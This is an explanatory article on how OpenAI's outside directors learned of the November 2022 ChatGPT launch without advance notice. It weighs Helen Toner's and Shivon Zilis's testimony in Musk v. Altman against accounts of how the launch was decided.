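# How OpenAI's board learned of the ChatGPT launch in November 2022, and what an overseer should be told beforehand

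## What was OpenAI's board there to oversee in 2022, and who sat on it?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try on a web page. More than 100 million people signed up within two months, faster growth than any earlier consumer product, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). A nonprofit with a nine-member board controlled the company at the time. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was on the board when ChatGPT launched, told a podcast that the board had heard nothing in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024).

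Anyone who pictures an ordinary company board will probably misjudge that remark. An ordinary company's directors answer to its shareholders and seldom expect to be told about each new product. OpenAI's directors had a more unusual role. Three of them also ran the company, so those three could hardly have learned of the launch from Twitter.

These are the main dates, from the creation of the for-profit company to the end of the lawsuit that put Toner's account before a jury:

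| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit board |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further $10 billion investment |
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI announces the end of the WilmerHale review, a law firm's investigation of the dismissal, and Altman's return to the board |
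| 28 May 2024 | Toner's podcast interview appears |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI restructures: the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the business becomes OpenAI Group |
| May 2026 | In *Musk v. Altman*, a jury finds that Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI and its leaders too late |

### A nonprofit in control of a company

Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

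By early 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars, much of it for computing power. They set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff into it. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that went to the nonprofit.

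The nonprofit also kept control. It owned all of a small intermediate company, OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the for-profit, as Fan and Nguyen explain. The nonprofit's directors therefore had final authority over both companies, and they owed their duty to the mission. Fan and Nguyen quote OpenAI's statement that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Everyone who invested in the company or worked for it signed papers accepting that its obligation to the Charter, OpenAI's published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later plans to restructure, relied heavily on this priority because OpenAI had not said that the new company's directors would be bound by it.

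Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts.

Investors in venture-backed startups usually insist on board seats, because a seat is one of the few ways to oversee a risky investment. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion by the end of 2022, which made it the main investor, but it had neither a board seat nor an observer when ChatGPT came out. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer only after the upheaval of November 2023.

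The board's role was to hold a business with investors and customers to a public purpose. Its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. It would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. A great deal of money depended on that decision, because Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI.

The 2019 announcement sets voting rules for payouts and conflicts of interest, but none for product launches. This is not very surprising, because OpenAI LP then employed around 100 people, and its leaders wrote that they could create the most value by working exclusively on new AI technologies, not commercial products. They designed the board's role for a research laboratory that expected to work out its business later. Private agreements may have gone further, but nothing in the public description gave the directors a say over a product like ChatGPT, or even a right to be told about it.

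Fan and Nguyen argue that the board lacked strong means of checking a dominant chief executive. This seems too harsh about the board's formal power, since the directors could dismiss Altman and did so in 2023, though they could not keep him out. The criticism is fairer when applied to the board's options short of dismissal. Because dismissal is so drastic, a board that relies mainly on it needs good information long before considering it.

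### The nine directors

The best dated source for the board's membership is OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the annual filing that US nonprofits make to the tax authorities. In it, OpenAI named the nine voting directors it had at the end of that year and reported that six were independent. In the table, "outside director" means a board member who was not an OpenAI employee or executive.

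| Director | Position in November 2022 | Status | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Executive | From 2015 to November 2023, and again from March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Executive | From 2017 to November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Executive | From 2017 to November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Outside | From April 2018, staying on after November 2023 |
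| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and venture investor | Outside | From March 2018 to January 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | Outside | From May 2021 to July 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Outside | From 2018 to November 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Outside | From September 2021 to November 2023 |
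| Shivon Zilis | Technology executive who had worked at three of Musk's companies | Outside | From 2020 to March 2023 |

The directors listed for the end of December 2022 were almost certainly also the board at the end of November. These returns include people who served for only part of a year: the one for 2021 lists both Toner, who joined that September, and Holden Karnofsky, who left in the autumn. If anyone had left during 2022, a tenth name should appear in that year's return. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which the commentator Loeber compiled from archived web pages and earlier filings before the 2022 return was available to him, also shows no changes that year. The five outside directors who left in 2023 all appear in the 2023 filing, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page summarises, so they were still in office after the launch.

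Only Zilis's start date is unclear. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement listed her as a director, but the tax return for that year did not, and at the trial she dated her service from 2020. Whichever date is right, she was on the board in 2022.

The six outside directors were not OpenAI executives, but some had ties to the company or its founders. Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI LP. Zilis had children with Musk, who had left the board in 2018 after falling out with the other founders. OpenAI also reported that related organisations paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each in 2022, and the other four outside directors nothing. The distinction between executives and outside directors is still the one that matters for who knew about ChatGPT.

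Altman ran the company that released ChatGPT, and Brockman and Sutskever worked there full time, so when Toner says that the board was not informed, she can only mean the six outside directors. This makes her complaint more precise, and in one way more serious. The outside directors were a majority of the nine-member board and could formally outvote the executives on anything, including Altman's job, but they relied largely on the three executives they were supposed to oversee for news of what the company was doing.

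### How word reached the outside directors

Part-time directors learn about a company at board meetings, where the chair and the chief executive usually set the agenda. At OpenAI, both were executives. Between meetings, managers may send written updates or arrange demonstrations. Demonstrations matter more at an AI company than at most others, because a director may learn things from an hour with an unreleased model that they would not learn from a slide. Directors also learn through informal contact, such as a phone call from the chief executive, a message from a worried researcher or a conversation over lunch. Informal contact is the only one of these routes that management does not control, and it works best for directors who are often in the building.

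OpenAI's outside directors spent little time on its business. OpenAI's tax return lists each of them at an average of three hours a week on the nonprofit, with another three for McCauley at related organisations. It lists the three executives at five hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. The figures are round and nearly identical within each group, so they look more like a convention than a record of hours worked. If they are accurate, the six outside directors together spent 18 hours a week on the nonprofit, less than half of one executive's 40-hour week.

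The nonprofit also had almost no staff who could investigate for the board. It reported two employees in 2022 and expenses of about $1.3 million. One was the corporate secretary, who spent three quarters of a 40-hour week on related organisations.

How often the board met is harder to establish. A nonprofit reports on its tax form whether it documents its board meetings, but not how many it holds. Sutskever later recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, but could not remember how often the board met.

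The matters brought to the directors are better documented, and some were routine. According to OpenAI's tax return for 2021, the secretary presented the filing to the board or someone it chose, and reminded directors every year of the policy on conflicts of interest. A committee of directors with no personal interest in the matter set the chief executive's pay.

The board also handled larger matters, according to testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Local News Matters reported that Zilis told the jury the board had considered a big contract to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two men disclosed the interest and did not vote. Zilis thought the deal was "super out of left field" compared with others the board had looked at, which suggests there had been a fair number. In July 2022, when the press was about to report that Musk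 was the father of her twins, she told Altman and Brockman, and the board decided she could stay. In 2023 she voted to approve the agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion.

Contracts, conflicts of interest, pay and filings are matters a board normally has to deal with, whatever its managers would prefer. No product launch is among them. That absence is only weak evidence, because lawyers at a trial ask about the decisions in dispute, and an uncontroversial product update in an ordinary meeting would rarely come up in testimony. Still, Daily Journal reported Toner's testimony that directors routinely went uninformed about major developments at the company, which points the same way. Musk's lawyers put that evidence before the jury because it suited their case, so it calls for some care, but she gave it under oath.

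OpenAI's nonprofit board was separate from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly created to review the safety of potentially risky models before release. A model could go through that review without the nonprofit board hearing of it.

### Notice, consultation and approval

People who argue about whether a board "should have been involved" in a decision often mean different things. A board can be involved at three levels, which require very different amounts of work from management.

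Notice means that the board hears of a decision before it takes effect. If a neighbour tells you on Friday that builders will start drilling on Monday, you have had notice. You cannot stop the drilling, but you can make plans, ask how long it will last, or point out that the wall is shared. An explanation given after the drilling starts is not notice, however full it is.

Consultation means that managers ask for the board's views while those views could still change the decision. The managers still make the decision and may reject the board's advice.

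Approval means a decision cannot go ahead without the board's consent. The Microsoft agreement of 2023 required this approval.

These levels reflect the difference between overseeing and managing. The governors of a school choose the head teacher, set the school's aims and check whether it is meeting them. They do not write the timetable, and a head who had to bring them every timetable would soon resign. But they would expect to be told that the school was about to open its doors to the whole town, even if they left the decision to the head. Managers sometimes resist telling a board things on the ground that the board should not be managing. That objection has some force against requiring approval, since a board that must consent to every release is close to running the company, but very little against requiring notice, which leaves the decision with the manager.

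Toner's remark about Twitter is a complaint about notice, the least demanding of the three.

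## What did OpenAI release on 30 November 2022, and how was the launch decided?

To judge a complaint about lack of notice, it helps to know what OpenAI's managers could have told the board, and how early.

The company announced ChatGPT in a blog post and a short series of tweets from Altman. In the post, OpenAI (2022) introduced a model that "interacts in a conversational way" and linked to a web page where people could try it. Use was free during what the company called a research preview, a public trial to gather feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, especially reports of harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. The company also ran a feedback contest, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid service.

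OpenAI was fairly frank about ChatGPT's faults. ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. It could fail on a question and then get it right after a slight rewording. It was wordy, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. Sometimes it followed harmful instructions or showed bias.

Altman was just as modest about this version of ChatGPT on Twitter. In tweets quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), he called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release", but he also predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal".

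### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A large language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow others, and uses this to continue whatever text a user supplies. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was one of the most powerful of these models. It had about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

A model that has only learned to continue text will not reliably do what people ask. Given the line "Write a poem about rain", it might continue with "Write a poem about snow", because lists of school exercises look like that. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI found it tricky to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted.

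OpenAI tried to fix this with InstructGPT, a version of its model tuned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. People also rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those rankings to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model then produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model allows a limited number of human rankings to guide far more training than people could supervise answer by answer.

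OpenAI began offering models from its next series, GPT-3.5, to developers in March 2022. It made ChatGPT from a model in this series that had finished training early that year. According to Scale, a training-data supplier quoted by VentureBeat, the GPT-3.5 model davinci-002 had learned from human-written examples and from model answers that had scored well but, unlike its successor, davinci-003, had not gone through full reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI released davinci-003 in the same week as ChatGPT, so developers had spent most of the year with the less thoroughly tuned version.

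OpenAI made ChatGPT by tuning a GPT-3.5 model for conversation. Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with help from a model's suggestions. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue format. To collect rankings, it took trainers' conversations with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It did several rounds of this.

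OpenAI showed the effect with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 before answering as if the visit had happened. OpenAI chose the example, so it probably makes the new model look better than it typically was, but it shows the kind of improvement the extra tuning was meant to produce.

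| | Before 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 models, available from March 2022 | A new model made from the GPT-3.5 series |
| Tuning | Mainly for following single instructions | Further tuning on conversations |
| Interface | Mainly an API, a connection through which other software sends text to the model | A chat page on the web |
| Price | Customers paid according to the amount of text | Free during the research preview |
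| Audience | Mostly developers | Anyone who signed up |

Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled in a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025) that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that, on the company's tests of ability, ChatGPT seemed to be "the same thing" with an interface that demanded less skill from the user. That reasonably describes what the model could do, but it leaves out the bottom half of the table, where the changes were largest. Someone who had never written code could now use the technology for free.

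### Two weeks in November

The idea was about a year old by then. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traced it to December 2021 and a project called WebGPT, which could search the internet and write answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and began building a similar one on top of GPT-3.5. Kahn dates the start of work to early 2022 and gives a technical motive, which was that a chatbot suited training on human feedback because people's replies would show when the software had done well.

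OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022, but hardly anyone took notice. Brockman told Kahn that test users had not known what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. According to a February 2023 Forbes article that Willison quotes, Altman and colleagues shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 and revived it in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman described releasing it to the public as almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

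Other members of the team remember being more confident. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that a private test had suggested people might really enjoy the chatbot. The team had given a prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and Fedus told The Verge that around 10 percent of them used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, had it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman and Fedus may have had different tests in mind. Both were also speaking after the chatbot had become famous, when it is easier to remember 10 percent daily use as a promising sign.

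Accounts largely agree on when OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT but differ more on who decided. According to The Verge, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the final call with two weeks left in November. Fedus and another researcher, Christina Kim, described Schulman's vote as the deciding one, with Altman also pushing for an early release. The New York Times reported that Altman approved the launch two weeks before the release, according to a summary in Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023).

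A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), gives Altman an even larger role in the launch. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had heard in late 2022 that Anthropic, a rival led by former OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei, was working on a chatbot. According to the story, Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

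These accounts are mostly compatible. A chief executive may set the pace and give consent while a senior researcher settles the argument within the team, and Fedus and Kim would have seen the team's argument more clearly than the chief executive's role. They spoke on the record, which counts in their favour. Reuters had four sources, but they were anonymous and recalling events more than three years old. The accounts conflict over where the push came from, with Reuters describing an order from the top and The Verge describing a debate that Schulman won. In every account Altman backed the launch about two weeks ahead, so this conflict makes little difference to the question of notice.

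Most of the software existed by then. The team cancelled its plans for Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November, and worked through to the end of the month. The team deliberately kept the product small. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled on the podcast that the first version did not save past conversations, even though the team expected people to want that. Until about the day before launch, the product was called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

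That same evening, Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled that perhaps five of the answers satisfied Sutskever, and that there was a real decision that night about whether to launch. So the mid-November decision was firm enough for people to cancel holidays, but it could still be reversed.

All three executives on the nonprofit board were close to the launch. Altman approved it, Sutskever tested the model, and OpenAI listed Brockman among the contributors in the launch post. Each had about two weeks to email the other six directors. Dozens of people outside the company, including some employees' friends, already had the prototype. If Toner is right that the outside directors heard nothing, these people knew more about the release than those six directors did.

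### Why OpenAI did not wait for GPT-4

OpenAI was already developing GPT-4, a much more capable model, and some of the team thought they should wait and build the chatbot on that. Others wanted something more polished. They had good reason for caution, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, had just released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and taken it offline after it generated false research.

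The people who wanted to go ahead had several reasons, and it is hard to say how much each of them weighed.

Schulman and Altman believed in getting AI into people's hands quickly, according to The Verge, which matches the purpose OpenAI gave publicly. On the podcast, Chen and Turley also defended releasing quickly. Turley said that one can always ask whether two more weeks of training would make a better model, but was glad the team had not waited, because it learned so much from users. The time of year also mattered. Mayne recalled that anything the company had not released by a certain point in November usually would not appear until February.

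Competition also seems to have influenced the launch. Besides the accounts of the four people who spoke to Reuters, there is New York Times reporting, cited by The Verge, that some team members worried about rivals releasing chatbots first. Forbes gave the excitement around Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as another reason. None of the team members The Verge interviewed named Anthropic as their own reason, but people seldom volunteer that they rushed a product out to beat a competitor. The reports of a race are probably true, at least for Altman. They are weaker evidence about Schulman, who had argued for the general chatbot on its merits.

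If fear of Anthropic drove the timing, that fear was partly misplaced. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but its founders were keeping it from the public because they feared starting an AI race (Singh 2026, *Anthropic*). It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this.

OpenAI's rush to be first was compatible with its staff's low expectations for ChatGPT. A small free trial takes few resources to release early, and Altman evidently thought that conversation with computers would matter even if this particular program did not.

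Fundraising is another possible motive, though no one has produced evidence that it set the launch date. OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the two. The company told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. OpenAI did need the money. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, before the cost of employee stock options. But the cynical reading is not very convincing, because executives planning to impress investors would hardly have chosen a chatbot that Brockman doubted would work, or released it with so little publicity.

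### The safety checks, and the staff who did not know

OpenAI described two main safeguards in the launch post. One was the training on human feedback, which it credited with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", though it gave no figures. The other was its Moderation API, a separate automatic filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content. The company expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content.

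Kim told The Verge that nobody had tested ChatGPT for security vulnerabilities when the two-week sprint began, so the team concentrated on red teaming, in which testers attack their own system to find its weak points. This was a serious effort for a small group, but two weeks that included a national holiday was a short time, and OpenAI did not say in the post what the testers found. On the night Sutskever asked his ten questions, the worry, by Chen's account, was whether the answers were good enough for anyone to care, not whether they were dangerous.

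It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint body with Microsoft, reviewed ChatGPT before release. The Verge's history of the sprint covers only the team's own testing. A formal review may have taken place, or OpenAI may have thought the earlier release of GPT-3.5 made one unnecessary.

The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved in the launch, "including those in safety functions", did not realise it had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023). The magazine's reporters had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). The reporters did not say how many safety staff were unaware of the launch or what jobs they held.

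This does not mean that OpenAI kept its safety researchers away from ChatGPT. The launch post's acknowledgements name more than 80 people, at a company of around 300. One of them is Jan Leike, who was among OpenAI's leading safety researchers. Some of the 80 probably worked only on the underlying model or the computers that ran it. The Atlantic's account fits a company where people working on a project knew about it but colleagues on other projects often did not.

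Such a company can leave its directors uninformed without anyone meaning to hide anything, so The Atlantic's report helps Altman in one respect, because it indicates that the outside directors were not the only people who weren't told. An outside director who hears nothing from the chief executive might still hope that a worried safety researcher would call, but in November 2022 some of those researchers did not know about the launch either.

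## How did the outside directors find out, and what did they do about it?

Toner made her remark about Twitter in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, released on 28 May 2024. It was her first long interview since OpenAI had closed its investigation of Altman's dismissal, and in part of it she explained why she and three other directors had dismissed him. She said that for years Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright.

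ChatGPT was her first example of this, and she gave three more. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that he had no personal investment in the fund and that it put the fund in his name to get started quickly. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. And after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said she had more examples that she could not share.

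The complaint about ChatGPT is probably the mildest of the four, because Toner accused Altman only of saying nothing, while the other three involve statements of his that she considered false or misleading. It was also the easiest to remember, and Hetzner (2024) put the line about Twitter in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

That emphasis has made her argument look weaker than it is. In the same interview she said that Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any single case, and that the four directors stopped believing him because the cases kept coming. She did not claim that his silence about ChatGPT was enough on its own to justify dismissing him.

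She was not neutral. She had lost a fight with Altman, and she and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Hetzner thought that her remarks alone could look like resentment, but pointed to other complaints from the same month. Leike had resigned over the resources OpenAI gave his safety team, and the actress Scarlett Johansson suspected the company of imitating her voice. Neither complaint involved the board, so they don't help much in deciding whether anyone told it about ChatGPT. The sworn testimony of 2026 is much better evidence.

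### Twitter, or an employee's question?

On 6 May 2026, the seventh day of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyers played the jury a video of Toner's pretrial deposition. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

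Reporters in the courtroom linked Toner's remark about being used to it to different events. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also quoted it in connection with ChatGPT. Local News Matters placed it after her concerns about GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and treated it as a comment on her whole time as a director. If that is right, some of the experience behind the remark came after the ChatGPT launch. Even so, she had been on the board for 14 months by November 2022, long enough to learn what to expect.

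The launch alone is weak evidence for her conclusion about Altman's motives. Many of OpenAI's own staff did not know about the release either, so Altman may not have thought to tell the board. That would still be a failing in a chief executive who answers to the board, but a different one from wanting to keep it uninformed. A pattern of earlier omissions would give her better grounds for suspicion if she remembers them accurately, but the trial reports give few details of them.

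A second account of how Toner heard the news seems to differ from the one about screenshots. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she testified that she first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another board member whether the board knew about it.

The two accounts are compatible. An employee might have asked a director whether the board knew, and the director might have passed the question to Toner, who then looked at Twitter and found it full of screenshots. Or she might have seen the screenshots first and assumed they showed another company demonstration, until she heard the employee's question and realized that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public. In either case, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" would be a fair, though incomplete, summary for a podcast.

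A reporter may also have attached the employee's question to the wrong product. Toner's deposition covered several releases, and Local News Matters reported that she had also been concerned to learn, after the fact, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. An employee might well have asked a director whether the board knew about that release. The news reports quote only fragments of the deposition, so settling the question would require the full transcript.

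If the employee spoke to the other director before 30 November, at least one outside director had a hint of the launch beforehand, though not from management. But Business Insider described Toner learning of a "release", which suggests that ChatGPT was already out. The employee's question also suggests a suspicion that the board might not know, since people do not usually ask whether a board is aware of something otherwise. If the story does concern ChatGPT, word reached the directors informally, but too late to give them notice of the launch.

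Toner is a firsthand witness only to what she heard. She cannot know whether Altman mentioned the chatbot privately to Hoffman, for example, so when she says "we" she must be relying partly on what other directors told her. The core of her account stayed the same between the podcast and the deposition, which counts slightly in its favour, but repeating a well-known public statement under oath does not add a second source, so that has to come from Zilis.

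### Did the whole board protest?

Zilis testified in person the same day and described a stronger reaction than Toner did. Robertson and colleagues reported her saying that the "entire board" had expressed "extreme concern" that something so "massive" had gone ahead without the directors hearing about it. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reposted an update from The Verge, adds that the matter came up in a board meeting.

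Zilis left the board in March 2023, so the meeting must have taken place within about four months of the launch. If Hoffman was there, it was no later than January. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* almost certainly misdates her remarks to the period when OpenAI was preparing the release, because directors who knew enough to object beforehand could not also have complained that nobody had told them about the launch.

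"The entire board" cannot be literally true either, because the three executives on the board had known about ChatGPT beforehand. Zilis presumably meant the outside directors, and perhaps only those who spoke.

Toner's lack of surprise and Zilis's "extreme concern" are compatible, since people can be angry about something they expected. But according to AIChief, Zilis also said the proposed energy contract with Helion was probably the only time she remembered feeling discomfort in the pit of her stomach, so ChatGPT apparently did not have that effect. The word "massive" also describes what the chatbot became rather than the modest trial of 30 November. Directors who met in the following months were probably reacting in part to the product's success, and might well have cared little if ChatGPT had flopped.

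The complaint could still be reasonable, because Zilis had a reason to care about public releases whether or not this one succeeded. In testimony quoted by California Insider, she said that it makes sense to avoid starting an arms race in the early phase of AGI development, and that there had been many discussions of how to do so. She was not talking about ChatGPT in the quoted passage, but a director with that worry would want to hear beforehand about a launch that might spur competitors to speed up.

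OpenAI's lawyers had plenty of grounds to challenge Zilis's credibility as a witness. She has four children with Musk and works for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Musk's lawyers also represented her at the trial, according to Robertson and colleagues. After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, and he said yes. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she became a director. OpenAI's side argued that she had kept him informed of the company's decisions while on the board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

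Questioning by Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, also cast some doubt on Zilis's memory. Eddy repeatedly compared her answers with those in her deposition, and the court twice watched video of the deposition answers. Zilis explained that she now recalled more messages because she had since gone through the documents many times. "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," Eddy replied. In the accounts by Robertson and colleagues and Local News Matters, however, Eddy pressed her on old messages, the founders' negotiations over OpenAI's structure and Musk's plans for Tesla, not on what the board heard about ChatGPT.

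There are also reasons to believe Zilis. She considered Altman a friend. After his dismissal she sent him a message of support saying she had no idea what was going on, which makes it unlikely that she and Toner had agreed on a story by then. Altman testified that she had advised him on how to keep Musk from attacking OpenAI on Twitter, according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). And although she worked for Musk, her notes and emails about his plans to bring OpenAI into Tesla damaged his case so much that Lopatto (2026), in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, thought the notes might be the most important evidence so far.

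Zilis is fairly convincing that nobody in management told the outside directors beforehand. She was there, the fact is simple, and Toner, who held a different position in OpenAI's quarrels, says the same. Zilis is less convincing about the size and unanimity of the protest. She was describing a meeting more than three years after it happened, in a lawsuit where evidence of a strong protest helped Musk, and the word "entire" was already too broad.

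### McCauley, Altman and the missing documents

The jury saw McCauley's video deposition on 7 May. In the part that Piedmont Exedra reported, she talked about trust and oversight in general. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, but it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed. By late 2023 she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She grouped her concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior managers had brought to the board.

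McCauley therefore supports Toner's account of the pattern. Like Toner, she voted for the dismissal and left the board after it failed, so she had the same interest in showing that the decision was sound. Her deposition is better evidence of what the directors thought by November 2023 than of what happened a year earlier.

Altman gave evidence on 12 May. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about board members' accusations of dishonesty, according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so. *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, from Bloomberg Government, reported that when Molo said business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that. OPB quoted him conceding that there had surely been times in his life when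 he did not tell the truth. These answers are about his character and can't be read as either an admission or a denial about the ChatGPT launch.

When OpenAI's new directors answered Toner in 2024, they defended the launch as a research project but did not claim that management had told the board, though they had a good opportunity to do so. Together with two outside directors' sworn accounts, this makes the lack of notice about as well established as it can be without the email records.

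The details are less well supported. Toner is the only source for the screenshots and, if Business Insider understood her correctly, for the employee's question. The claim that the whole board protested comes from Zilis.

Documents from the time would fill in more of the story than further recollections. Emails from the second half of November 2022 would show whether Altman had mentioned the chatbot to any of the six, perhaps in passing. Minutes of the board's next few meetings would show who complained, in what terms, and whether they asked for anything. Accounts from Hoffman, Hurd and D'Angelo of what each knew would also help. Hoffman is an obvious person to ask because he co-founded LinkedIn, and an executive might well have sought his informal opinion on a consumer product.

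### From the launch to the dismissal

Zilis described a complaint, but in the words that reporters quoted, she did not mention a new reporting rule, a promise from Altman or any follow-up. The minutes might show that the directors asked for one or more of these. The episode did not stop the board from backing management on a far bigger matter, the Microsoft agreement of 2023.

By the end of July 2023, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left the board, and nobody had replaced them. The outside directors had lost their majority, leaving D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner tied with three executives. They could not have dismissed Altman, or imposed anything else on him, without at least one executive's vote.

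Sutskever supplied that vote. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever reached out and expressed serious concerns about Altman. According to The Verge (2026), some of his material, including screenshots, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalled that either D'Angelo or the three outside directors together had asked him to collect screenshots to support what he was telling them. He produced a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

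Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that she was concerned about the chaos this caused, not about safety. Toner was having separate difficulties with Altman over the October paper, and in November a dispute arose over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, needed a safety review. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November.

The ChatGPT launch played a small part in Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one action, led to it. In the report that Slashdot quotes, she cited Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and two senior managers' concerns about how he ran the company. The launch belongs under resistance to oversight, as one item among several, and was almost a year old by the time of the dismissal.

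Not being told about the launch could have been a personal grievance for at most three of the four directors who voted. Sutskever had tested ChatGPT the night before its release, so nobody had hidden it from him. He might have thought it wrong that his colleagues did not know, but he could have told them himself.

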